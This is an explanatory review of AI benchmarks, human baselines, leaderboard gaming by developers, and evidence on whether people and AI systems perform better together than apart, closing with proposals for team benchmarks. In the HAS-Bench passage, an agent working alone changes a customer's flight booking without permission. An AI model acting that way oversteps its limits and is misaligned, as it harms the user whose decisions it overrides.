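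Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Koch and colleagues assigned each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author, so the figure leaves out the contributions of other partners. In half of the computer vision tasks, at least 71.9 per cent of papers that used a dataset used one made for another task. Only 7.49 per cent of the papers on generating images used datasets designed for that task.

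Some concentration is healthy, because researchers can't compare methods without sharing a test. The catalogue covers older papers poorly, and a count of uses is a poor measure of the effort behind each one. Koch and colleagues suggest that the twelve institutions shape what the field works on, but they say evidence for this was beyond the scope of their study. They also didn't record which datasets had a human baseline, so their figures aren't direct evidence for or against the steering claim.

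Benchmark use looks much less concentrated in company announcements from 2025. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in them, of which 63.2 per cent appeared in only one company's announcements. The most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, appeared in just under half of the announcements. Companies didn't agree on what the tests measured. Only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming test, presented it as a test of coding, while others said it measured reasoning or "cost-efficient intelligence". Companies have more freedom to choose their tests than the academic researchers in the earlier study had, and they can choose ones that make their models look good.

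### What makes a comparison with people unfair

A machine's win over a person means little unless both faced roughly the same task. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) identifies seven ways a game can favour one side.

| Difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | OpenAI Five received the health of every visible unit as data, while a person has to click on each one |
| Output | It could name an action and target directly, while a person has to move a mouse accurately |
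| Experience | A program can practise for far longer than a human lifetime |
| Knowledge | Deep Blue had stored openings and endgames, which human players can't look up during a match |
| Computation | Programs search positions that a person would need extra boards to work through |
| Psychology | People get tired and anxious |
| Common sense | A person guesses that a coin is worth collecting and that fire is dangerous, which a program may have to learn |

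The last difference usually favours people. The first difference may have affected AlphaStar's results. It won its ten private games when it could see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden from every player. DeepMind then made it move a camera around as people do, and it lost the live game. One loss doesn't prove that the camera made the difference, but a result can depend on details like this, which the final score leaves out.

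Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require a machine that was practically a human being, with a human's life experience. They also consider giving people the same aids as the machine, but point out that this would lead to an absurd match in which one algorithm chooses both sides' moves. Top-level correspondence chess has come fairly close to that.

Unfairness matters less if the aim is to help someone. Canaan and colleagues observe that superhuman speed and access to information, which look like cheating in a game, may be what people want from a machine in practical work. Removing these advantages to improve a contest could therefore make the machine less useful as an assistant.

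Standing tests have similar problems, and readers often can't detect them. Of the 101 reports that Kang and colleagues checked, only one mentioned a time limit for the human participants, and 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it came from. To see how much these details matter, they tested 100 people online on 960 two-choice questions from ten benchmarks.

| Viewing conditions | Human accuracy |
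|---|---|
| Image for 80 milliseconds, then the question | 66.9% |
| Question, then image for 80 milliseconds | 68.7% |
| Image for as long as the person wanted, then the question | 75.8% |
| Question, then image for as long as the person wanted | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 scored higher than people in the first condition, but only six did in the last. Whether most of the models counted as "superhuman" therefore depended on how long people had looked at the pictures.

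A published baseline can also be too high to reproduce. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score was 98.95 per cent, but people tested later never averaged more than 60.6 per cent. They couldn't zoom in and saw only a sample of the questions, so the original figure may still be right. The gap shows that a human score is hard to interpret without a description of how people took the test.

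The leaderboard would record only whether people or the model had the higher average, not which questions each got right. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even in the easiest condition, and people correctly answered many that the models missed. A person and a model working together might therefore do better than either alone, if they could tell whose answer to trust.

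Better reporting would help with some of this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers would report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and the time, resources and incentive to try hard that they had.

### The tests of 2025 and 2026

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions from early 2025, continued the search for tasks that machines couldn't yet do. Leading models answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly when it came out, partly because the exam excluded questions that such models could already answer. Scores rose several-fold within a year.

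According to Baack and colleagues, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam first planned to call it "Humanity's Last Stand", and 41 per cent of its questions are mathematical. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 per cent of the mentions of the exam in company announcements that year came after this criticism. The organisers later issued a refined set of 1,000 questions. Specialists wrote the original questions, but nobody works with the model while it answers them.

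OpenAI's GDPval (2025) is closer to ordinary work. Professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks such as drafting a legal brief, and other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 per cent of these comparisons. The model still works alone in this test. OpenAI estimated how much time and money a professional might save by checking the model's work and redoing it when necessary, but this was a calculation and isn't part of the main score.

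METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses people as a ruler. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then fitted a curve to a model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, and h is the model's "time horizon". The people and the model work separately. The choice of people matters here too, because outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. A task that counts as an hour by the contractors' times would count as between about 3 and 12 minutes by the maintainers'.

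Programming competitions still match machines against human finalists. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat an OpenAI system, which came second. Two months later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university contest, while the best human team solved 11. The students work together in teams of three, but none of them had the machine as a teammate.

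Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, removed the human players when it opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament between language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, observe that current evaluations commonly leave people out. All five of these tests do so in the sense that matters for assistance, because people write the questions, set the pace, act as opponents or judge the results, but don't share the task with the model.

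### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023, is a partial exception. A visitor asks a question of their own, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess. If models A and B have ratings a and b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

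The ranking has no answer key or human baseline, and visitors decide what counts as a good answer. It became influential enough that Baack and colleagues used it when choosing which companies to study.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, argues that the Arena's ranking favoured large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose to publish only their best result. If 27 versions were equally good and chance shifted each measured rating by a typical 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high. That rating would imply winning nearly 53 per cent of votes against an equally good model, instead of 50. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights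 had together received less than a third. In their experiment, training on Arena data roughly doubled a model's win rate on a related test.

The Arena's operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to every developer, and they disputed several figures, including the share of votes that went to open models. They also objected that the training experiment had used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of the Arena's human voters. The last objection is fair, but it doesn't address the complaint about choosing the best of many private versions. Votes cast after a model's release reduce that advantage because they don't depend on the lucky early results.

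Even without any such advantage, a vote records only which answer someone preferred just after reading them. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in April 2025 was tuned for conversation and ranked second, but the version it released ranked far lower when the Arena tested it. A visitor who asks for help with a broken program can vote before running the suggested fix, and the Arena doesn't ask whether the fix worked.

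## Whether the best system alone makes the best teammate

The steering claim describes little harm if systems that score higher alone also help people more. In some games, a higher solo score has not always meant a higher team score, as with the Hanabi programs and the chess partners for weaker players. But in those games the person and the program had to coordinate their moves. Outside games, people often just read a machine's answer and decide whether to use it, so it is less obvious how a more accurate answer could help them less.

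### Knowing when to hand over

Suppose a person has 100 cases to decide and gets advice from one of two systems. System A is right more often but doesn't show when its confidence is low, so the person always follows it. System B marks its low-confidence cases, and the person decides those.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when working alone | 90 | 86 |
| Answers the person accepts | 100, of which 90 are right | 70, of which 69 are right |
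| Cases the person decides | None | 30, of which 24 are right |
| Right answers for the team | 90 | 93 |

System B would have got only 17 of the 30 doubtful cases right, so handing them to the person adds seven correct answers. System A makes ten mistakes, but the person can't find them without redoing all 100 cases.

System B's advantage comes from its warnings, not its lower accuracy. If system A could pick out 80 cases and get 79 of them right, and the same person got 16 of the other 20 right, that team would get 95 right. The person also has to be fairly good at the doubtful cases. If the person got 21 of them right instead of 24, the two teams would tie.

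*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a person who either accepts the system's answer or ignores it and solves the case themselves. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β, and solving the case subtracts λ for the effort.

| | Decision is right | Decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts the answer | 1 | −β |
| Person solves the case | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

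Let p be the system's confidence in its answer and a the person's own accuracy. Accepting is at least as good as solving, on average, when

p − (1 − p)β ≥ a − (1 − a)β − λ,

which simplifies to

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time, with β = 1 and λ = 0.1, should accept any answer in which the system's confidence is at least 75 per cent. Below that level, the system's accuracy makes no difference to the team, because the person discards its answers. A developer can therefore give up some accuracy on those answers if this makes the system right more often on the answers people accept.

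Counting the person's effort can change which system makes the better teammate in the example. If every mistake loses 1 point, the team with system A scores 90 − 10 = 80. The team with system B scores 93 − 7 − 30λ, which is more than 80 only if λ is below 0.2. So if the effort of solving a case deducts more than a fifth of the points a right answer adds, the person is better off with the system that is more accurate alone.

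Bansal and colleagues then tried to train systems for the team's benefit. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, of which two covered credit, one reoffending and one deaths in hospital. On each dataset they tested two kinds of model, training each kind once for accuracy and once for the team's expected payoff, which made 12 comparisons. Training for the team raised the expected payoff in ten of them, but usually reduced accuracy somewhat.

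The results look much weaker when measured by the points the team earned. Expected payoff gives more credit for a right answer if the system was more confident in it, whereas points depend only on whether the decision was right and who made it. Training for the team lowered the points in nine of the 12 comparisons, including all eight on real data. The three improvements came from artificial datasets, one of which Bansal and colleagues had built to illustrate their argument. In one of the credit tasks, the simpler model trained for the team had low confidence in every case and left every decision to the person. The team earned 0.5 points per case, compared with 0.575 when the model was trained for accuracy.

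The researchers suspected that the training software was getting stuck, so they searched exhaustively through simple models that used two features of each case. Even when they searched directly for the model that scored the most points, the change on new cases from the real datasets was between −0.016 and +0.007 points per case.

The people in these experiments were simulated users who always made the rational choice and took the system's confidence at face value. Kulveit and colleagues' *Position*, a 2026 paper that criticises AI evaluation for focusing on replacing people, cites Bansal and colleagues as showing that greater accuracy can hurt a team because people struggle to predict complex models. The simulated users had no such trouble, so the experiments couldn't test that explanation. The experiments show that the most accurate system need not be the best teammate, but they give little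 reason to think the difference is large in practice.

### When the person makes the result worse

Experiments with real people are more informative, and there are now hundreds of them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the experiments yielded 370 effect sizes. To compare results on different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is roughly

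g = (team's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation,

with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the team did better by half of the typical spread in scores.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team v. people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team v. the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
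| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks was estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

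On average, AI made people better, but leaving the task to whichever of the two was stronger would have worked even better. Where the AI was better than people, working with it improved their results by 0.74, more than the overall average, so this isn't evidence that strong systems make bad teammates. Someone who has to make the decision personally, perhaps because the law requires it, seems to get more help from a system that is better than they are, but they would do better still by always agreeing with it.

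One set of experiments in the review used the same interface and participant pool for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both of the tasks below.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI working alone scored the same on both tasks, but the human-AI team scored below it at spotting fake reviews and far above it on the other task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. People are poor at spotting fake reviews, and presumably just as poor at spotting the AI's mistakes about them.

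Some simple arithmetic shows why a strong system is hard to improve on. Let s be the share of cases the system gets right. Suppose that the person corrects a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones. The team's accuracy is then

T = s + (1 − s)f − sd.

A person who checks every answer improves on the system's result only if f/d is greater than s/(1 − s), where s is the share of answers the system gets right, f is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and d is the share of its right answers that the person spoils. If the system is right 73 per cent of the time, the person has to correct wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoil right ones. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19. A better system leaves fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil, so unless people also get better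 at telling them apart, having them check every answer will increasingly lower the result.

In more than 95 per cent of the combinations in these experiments, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to say whether that works better. The review only included experiments that also tested people and AI working alone, so it excluded tasks that one or both couldn't do without the other. Those probably include some of the cases where partnership is most useful.

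The 2024 review mostly covered older kinds of AI, but newer systems show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI, which includes chatbots, and found 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier review. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step, so some figures may be wrong, but the overall result is more believable because it agrees with the conventional review.

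Of the 1,955 effect sizes in the newer analysis, only 171 included a result for the AI alone. The rest, about nine-tenths, can show that people did better with AI than without it, but not whether the team did better than the AI alone. Teams that divided the work between people and AI did better on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, because the studies of these teams may have differed in other ways too.

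### The same users with a better model

For the steering claim, it matters whether a model that ranks higher alone also ranks higher with people. An experiment can test this by giving similar people different models. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) did so with 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that developers commonly use to advertise their models.

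The main study included 650 online workers, who were paid a small bonus for each right answer. Participants answered three questions alone and nine while chatting with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Half were supposed to try each question themselves before turning to the chatbot, and the rest could use it straight away.

| | GPT-4o's average lead over Llama |
|---|---|
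| Models alone | 25 percentage points |
| With people who used the chatbot straight away | 9 percentage points |
| With people who tried the question first | 5 percentage points |

The stronger model was still the better partner on average, but most of its lead disappeared. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did much better than people alone and clearly worse than GPT-4o alone. People sometimes left out part of the question, which lowers any model's accuracy. But they also caught some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

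The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how a lead can shrink without changing hands. It can also be written as

T = f + s(1 − f − d).

If people correct wrong answers at the same rate, f, with both models and spoil right answers at the same rate, d, the better model stays ahead as long as f + d is less than 1, but its lead shrinks by that fraction. A lead of 25 points becomes 9 if f + d is 0.64, and 5 if it is 0.8. Real conversations are more complicated, since a person can also change the model's answer by asking a different question. The order would reverse only if people were worse at handling the better model's mistakes, perhaps because those mistakes are more persuasive or come with no warning, as with system A.

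A 25-point lead can shrink a lot and still be a lead. But models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard are often only a point or two apart, and a difference that small could easily disappear or reverse when people work with the models. ChatBench compared only two models, so it can't show how often this happens.

A model's solo results were also a poor guide to which questions people would get right when using it. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question alone and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if the two accuracies had differed only by chance.

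However, some of the mismatch came from the format of benchmark questions rather than from teamwork. Leaderboards often require a model to reply with only the letter of its answer. Those scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points. When Chang and colleagues still tested the models alone but let them answer in their own words, as they do in a chat, the average difference fell to 10 points.

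A model that looks useless on a leaderboard, because it solves almost no tasks alone, can still help people solve more of them. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used programming tasks that combined vague requirements or diagrams, which models handled badly, with tedious coding that people would rather not do by hand. It kept a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5 per cent of the examples and other leading models at most 10 per cent. Working alone, the models tested solved 0.67 per cent of the final tasks and the 45 human participants solved 18.89 per cent. With AI, the participants solved 31.11 per cent. Because the study selected tasks that models fail alone, the result doesn't show how common such tasks are in ordinary programming.

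### Software developers

METR's first trial of how AI affects programmers' speed in their normal work ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The trial shows that tools capable of writing code can slow down an expert, but it didn't test how the AI would have done alone.

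METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). With AI, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time on tasks, and 47 new developers took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

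Other evidence from 2026 suggests larger gains, but it is weaker. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents put the typical increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how much people's impressions had differed from measured speeds in the past. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From that figure, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the public code for OpenAI's programming tool Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours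 without AI.

These findings suggest that programming tools became more helpful as they became more capable, which is evidence against a sharp split between solo and team scores. The developers also had more practice with the tools by then, so better models may not explain all of the change.

Developers had also changed how they worked. Some told METR that they ran agents on one task while doing something else. When a person delegates a whole task, the agent helps by finishing it alone, so assistance and solo performance are hard to separate.

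### Doctors and diagnosis

Medical studies have found both large gains for people using AI and large leads for AI working alone. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students in which those with access to a language model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of the students with the model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Access to a much more knowledgeable model evidently helped the students a great deal, but the comparison with unaided students doesn't show whether they contributed anything to the model's answers.

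In October 2026, Microsoft published a much more prominent study in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes how the test works. Whoever is being tested starts without all the facts and decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. Another language model holds the case file and reveals information on request.

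| | Difficult cases | More typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | 47% |
| Physicians without references | 22% | – |

The emergency-case figure for physicians comes from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), which doesn't specify whether the physicians had references in that part of the test. They were generalists working alone, whereas doctors normally consult specialists about a baffling case.

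None of the reported results came from a physician working with MAI-DxO, and the next study may not test that combination either. International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that a planned hospital study in Boston will assess how the system performs alongside clinicians. But according to EconoTimes, patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will then compare its assessments with those physicians make independently.

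The separate scores don't show whether the physicians solved any of the cases that MAI-DxO missed. If they did, a pair could in principle beat 83 per cent. To do so, a physician checking MAI-DxO's diagnoses would have to correct wrong ones at nearly five times the rate at which they overruled right ones. The experiments on hotel reviews suggest that this is difficult for someone much less accurate than the system. Doctors might do better in a different role, such as examining the patient and supplying observations that no case file contains, but a test based on written cases can't measure this.

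## Benchmarks that score a person and a machine together

A benchmark can also score how well a person and an AI system do a task together. Several researchers want such tests to become standard. They expect developers to improve whatever benchmarks measure, so they hope measuring joint performance will lead to better assistants.

### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson call these tests "centaur evaluations", after a chess term for a person who plays with an engine. Their project's web page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists what a designer must specify: who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the outcome, including any limits on time and computation.

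They describe a team much as economists describe a firm. If K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes a person spends, the performance of a team using model i is

Y = fᵢ(K, L).

The person working alone scores fᵢ(0, L), the model working alone scores fᵢ(K, 0), and ∂fᵢ/∂L is the gain from another minute of the person's time. As an invented example, suppose someone who scores 40 alone works for half an hour with each of two models.

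| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 50 |
| Person and model together | 84 | 75 |
| Gain over the person alone | 44 | 35 |
| Gain over the model alone | 4 | 25 |

Model A would rank first by team score, although the person adds very little to its result. Ranking models by how much the person adds would put Model B first, but a developer could raise a model's rank by making it worse at working alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson recommend reporting the separate scores and both gains, which avoids the problem unless a single ranking is needed.

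In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that machines which copy existing human abilities become better substitutes for workers, who then lose economic and political bargaining power. A fully automated economy could in principle share its wealth widely, but people whose work nobody needed would be in a weak position to demand a share. Haupt adds that developers who measure how well models do human tasks will improve models at those tasks and not at working with people.

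Team scores are only loosely connected to wages, however. If a tool doubles every translator's output but customers don't want twice as much translation, agencies may employ fewer translators. Developers can also raise a team score by making the model better at working alone, as with model A. Team benchmarks could therefore show buyers which system helps people most and still not protect anyone's job.

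### The "replacement paradigm"

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "replacement paradigm" for the habit of comparing an AI working alone with a person working alone, on the assumption that a successful system will do the job without the person. They would keep these tests for some purposes, like checking that a self-driving car is safe on its own. But they think the tests neglect abilities that matter in a partner, such as asking useful questions, admitting uncertainty or helping someone learn.

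They propose three levels of testing:

1. Test the model alone, as a quick and cheap check of its basic abilities.
2. Test it with simulated people while developing how it collaborates.
3. Test it with real people when it is close to release, or when nobody has measured team performance in that field before.

The proposed measures cover how smoothly the person and the AI work together and the team's results, including their quality, speed and originality. They also cover effects on the person, including learning, mental effort, a sense of control and whether the person relies on the AI at the right times. How much each measure matters would depend on the work. For instance, if an AI drafts a document for someone to edit later, the draft should be easy to revise.

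One proposal is to start with software. Participants would work on real issues from open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two working separately and exchanging results. Researchers would record how many issues were resolved in each condition, how long this took, how good the code was, and whether people overruled the AI when they should have. They would also test participants' unaided programming before and after, because a tool could raise the team's score while its user's own skills decline.

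Two of the paper's citations don't support their claims very well. One is the 2015 ImageNet paper by Russakovsky and colleagues, which Kulveit and colleagues cite for the premise that benchmarks steer AI progress. It is the organisers' account of their own competition, and it documents rapid progress at recognising objects in photographs. But it doesn't compare computer vision with a field that had no such competition, so it can't show how far the benchmark directed research. Koch and Peterson's history of the DARPA contests would have been a better source, though it doesn't isolate the effect of benchmarks either.

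The paper also cites Siu and colleagues' 2021 Hanabi experiment as an example of "creative breakthroughs" when people work with AI. The experiment didn't measure creativity, and its learned partner did not score significantly higher than the rule-based one. Elsewhere in the paper, Kulveit and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that researchers can run team tests in cooperative games, and it does support that claim.

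### CentaurEval

CentaurEval, a programming benchmark by Luo and colleagues, already includes versions of three of those four conditions. They began with ordinary programming problems and added obstacles for the AI, such as vague requirements, rules that appeared only in a diagram, old code with almost no documentation and constraints specific to one business. To slow down unaided programmers, they added repetitive code, fiddly configuration and unfamiliar software libraries, and they set a 60-minute limit.

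This produced 45 templates at three levels of difficulty, covering software development, machine learning and data science. An AI agent filled in details such as the company and the amount of data, so each participant got a fresh version. Luo and colleagues tried the standard model on 20 versions of each template and the other leading models on ten. Under their limits of 5 and 10 per cent, each model could therefore succeed on at most one version of each template.

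The participants were 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used AI for coding. Each attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running Claude Sonnet 4. Copilot also attempted 450 tasks alone, and again with a researcher who fixed procedural failures but gave no help with the solution.

| Condition | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks | 95% confidence interval |
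|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2–1.9% |
| AI with procedural help | 4.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7–4.9% |
| Person alone | 36.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 12.1–28.2% |
| Person with AI | 43.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 22.5–41.3% |

People solved 28 of 90 tasks with AI and 17 of 90 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). The gain was largest on the hard tasks, but the counts there were small, with seven solved with AI and two without. About half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, so the AI seems to have contributed ideas as well as typing.

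Luo and colleagues describe the tasks as intractable for both models and unaided people, but they tested only models when deciding which tasks to accept, and people working alone solved more than a third of the easy ones. The tasks also included tedious parts meant to make AI useful, which probably increased its benefit to people. CentaurEval doesn't yet show how models rank as partners, because people worked with only one of the five models and the other four were compared only without human collaborators.

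### Freelance jobs with human feedback

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 322 simple jobs from Upwork, an online freelance marketplace where the researchers work. Clients had already paid people to do these jobs, which included translation, data entry and web development. Experienced freelancers turned each job description into a list of 5 to 20 criteria. An agent passed if its work met all the criteria they had marked critical or important. When it failed, a freelancer usually commented on each criterion and the agent tried again.

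| Model | Passed on the first attempt | Passed by the end of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Some of the improvement may have come just from trying again, since Yi and colleagues didn't report a second attempt without feedback. The comments also addressed the criteria used to judge whether the work passed, and few clients give such precise instructions. The order of the models barely changed. Here the agent does the job and a person marks it, which is closer to supervising automation than to working together.

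Yi and colleagues also ask when the feedback is worth paying for. If a method succeeds with probability s, costs c and produces something worth V when it succeeds, its expected net value is sV − c. A more reliable but more expensive method H is worth choosing over a cheaper method L when V exceeds

V* = (c_H − c_L) / (s_H − s_L).

With Claude Sonnet 4, feedback raised the pass rate by about 11.5 percentage points. If the feedback added $10 to the average cost of a job, it would pay for itself on jobs worth more than about $87.

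### Collaborative Gym and later benchmarks

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) provides a shared workspace where a person and an agent plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper, or analyse a table of data. Both can edit the result and send messages without waiting for a turn. In the trip-planning task, the first request may not mention all of the traveller's preferences, so the agent may have to ask about them. Researchers can run the tasks with real or simulated people.

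Several groups have built on it in 2026. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions with simulated people and found that adding collaborators could lower performance if nothing organised their work. A shared memory helped when combined with a rule requiring one designated member to approve certain actions. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) covers the resources a collaboration uses as well as its quality, and includes a caution that a shorter conversation isn't always better.

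*CollabSkill* (2026) pairs real workers with agents on tasks from the workers' own occupations. The results rank the agents and indicate how skilled people are at using AI, according to Stanford SALT Lab's *Enabling and Evaluating Human-Agent Collaboration*, the site for Collaborative Gym.

In *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals doing their own work with Claude and other tools. Of 692 AI contributions that people acted on, they used 66 per cent unchanged, modified 19 per cent and rejected 15 per cent. One architect liked how Claude had arranged the rooms in a floor plan but rebuilt some of the walls in a separate design program. Claude would not have seen this correction, and a test that scored only its plan would not have captured it.

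Other new benchmarks simulate the collaboration. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies human involvement from none to continuous. In one example, a customer with a business-class booking wants to switch to the cheapest economy flights a day later. Working alone, the agent kept the business-class cabin and changed the booking without permission. As an equal partner, it asked about the cabin and got the booking right. With a person leading, it also got the booking right but took 50 per cent more turns. Across the benchmark, equal partnership raised scores by up to 36.7 points over full automation, but further human involvement sometimes lowered them.

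Two benchmarks offer evidence on whether the model that works best alone is also the best partner, but neither includes people. In *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), a model either does a task itself or writes advice for a weaker model that does it. The rankings for the two roles were only modestly correlated, and the model that did best at the work lost as an adviser on five of seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did best with no advice. A weak model may use advice less well than a person would, so these results could exaggerate the problem.

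In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) found a closer relationship between general ability and teamwork. They put 19 models in teams with other AI models and a scripted teammate who caused trouble, for example by withholding a fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. To separate teamwork from ability, they scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. General ability predicted much of the teamwork score, but the scores of models with nearly equal ability still differed by up to 11 points.

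### Objections to team benchmarks

Tests with people are slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share software and recruit through crowd-work sites, and that only systems near release would need the full test. They point to Chatbot Arena as a precedent, but its visitors only compare answers, which takes much less effort than finishing a task. Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest that companies could compare models by testing them with users of their existing products. Their own project shows the practical difficulties, since its page describes the evaluations as still "being prepared".

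People also differ in skill and motivation, which makes scores noisy. A study that has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two models' team scores needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

answers per model, where p is the typical share of right answers. If p is 0.65, a difference of 10 percentage points requires about 360 answers per model, and a difference of 2 points requires about 9,100. At nine answers per person, as in ChatBench, that is roughly 1,000 people for each model. The true number would probably be higher, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. Team tests can therefore identify large differences at a reasonable cost, but they would struggle to separate neighbours on a leaderboard.

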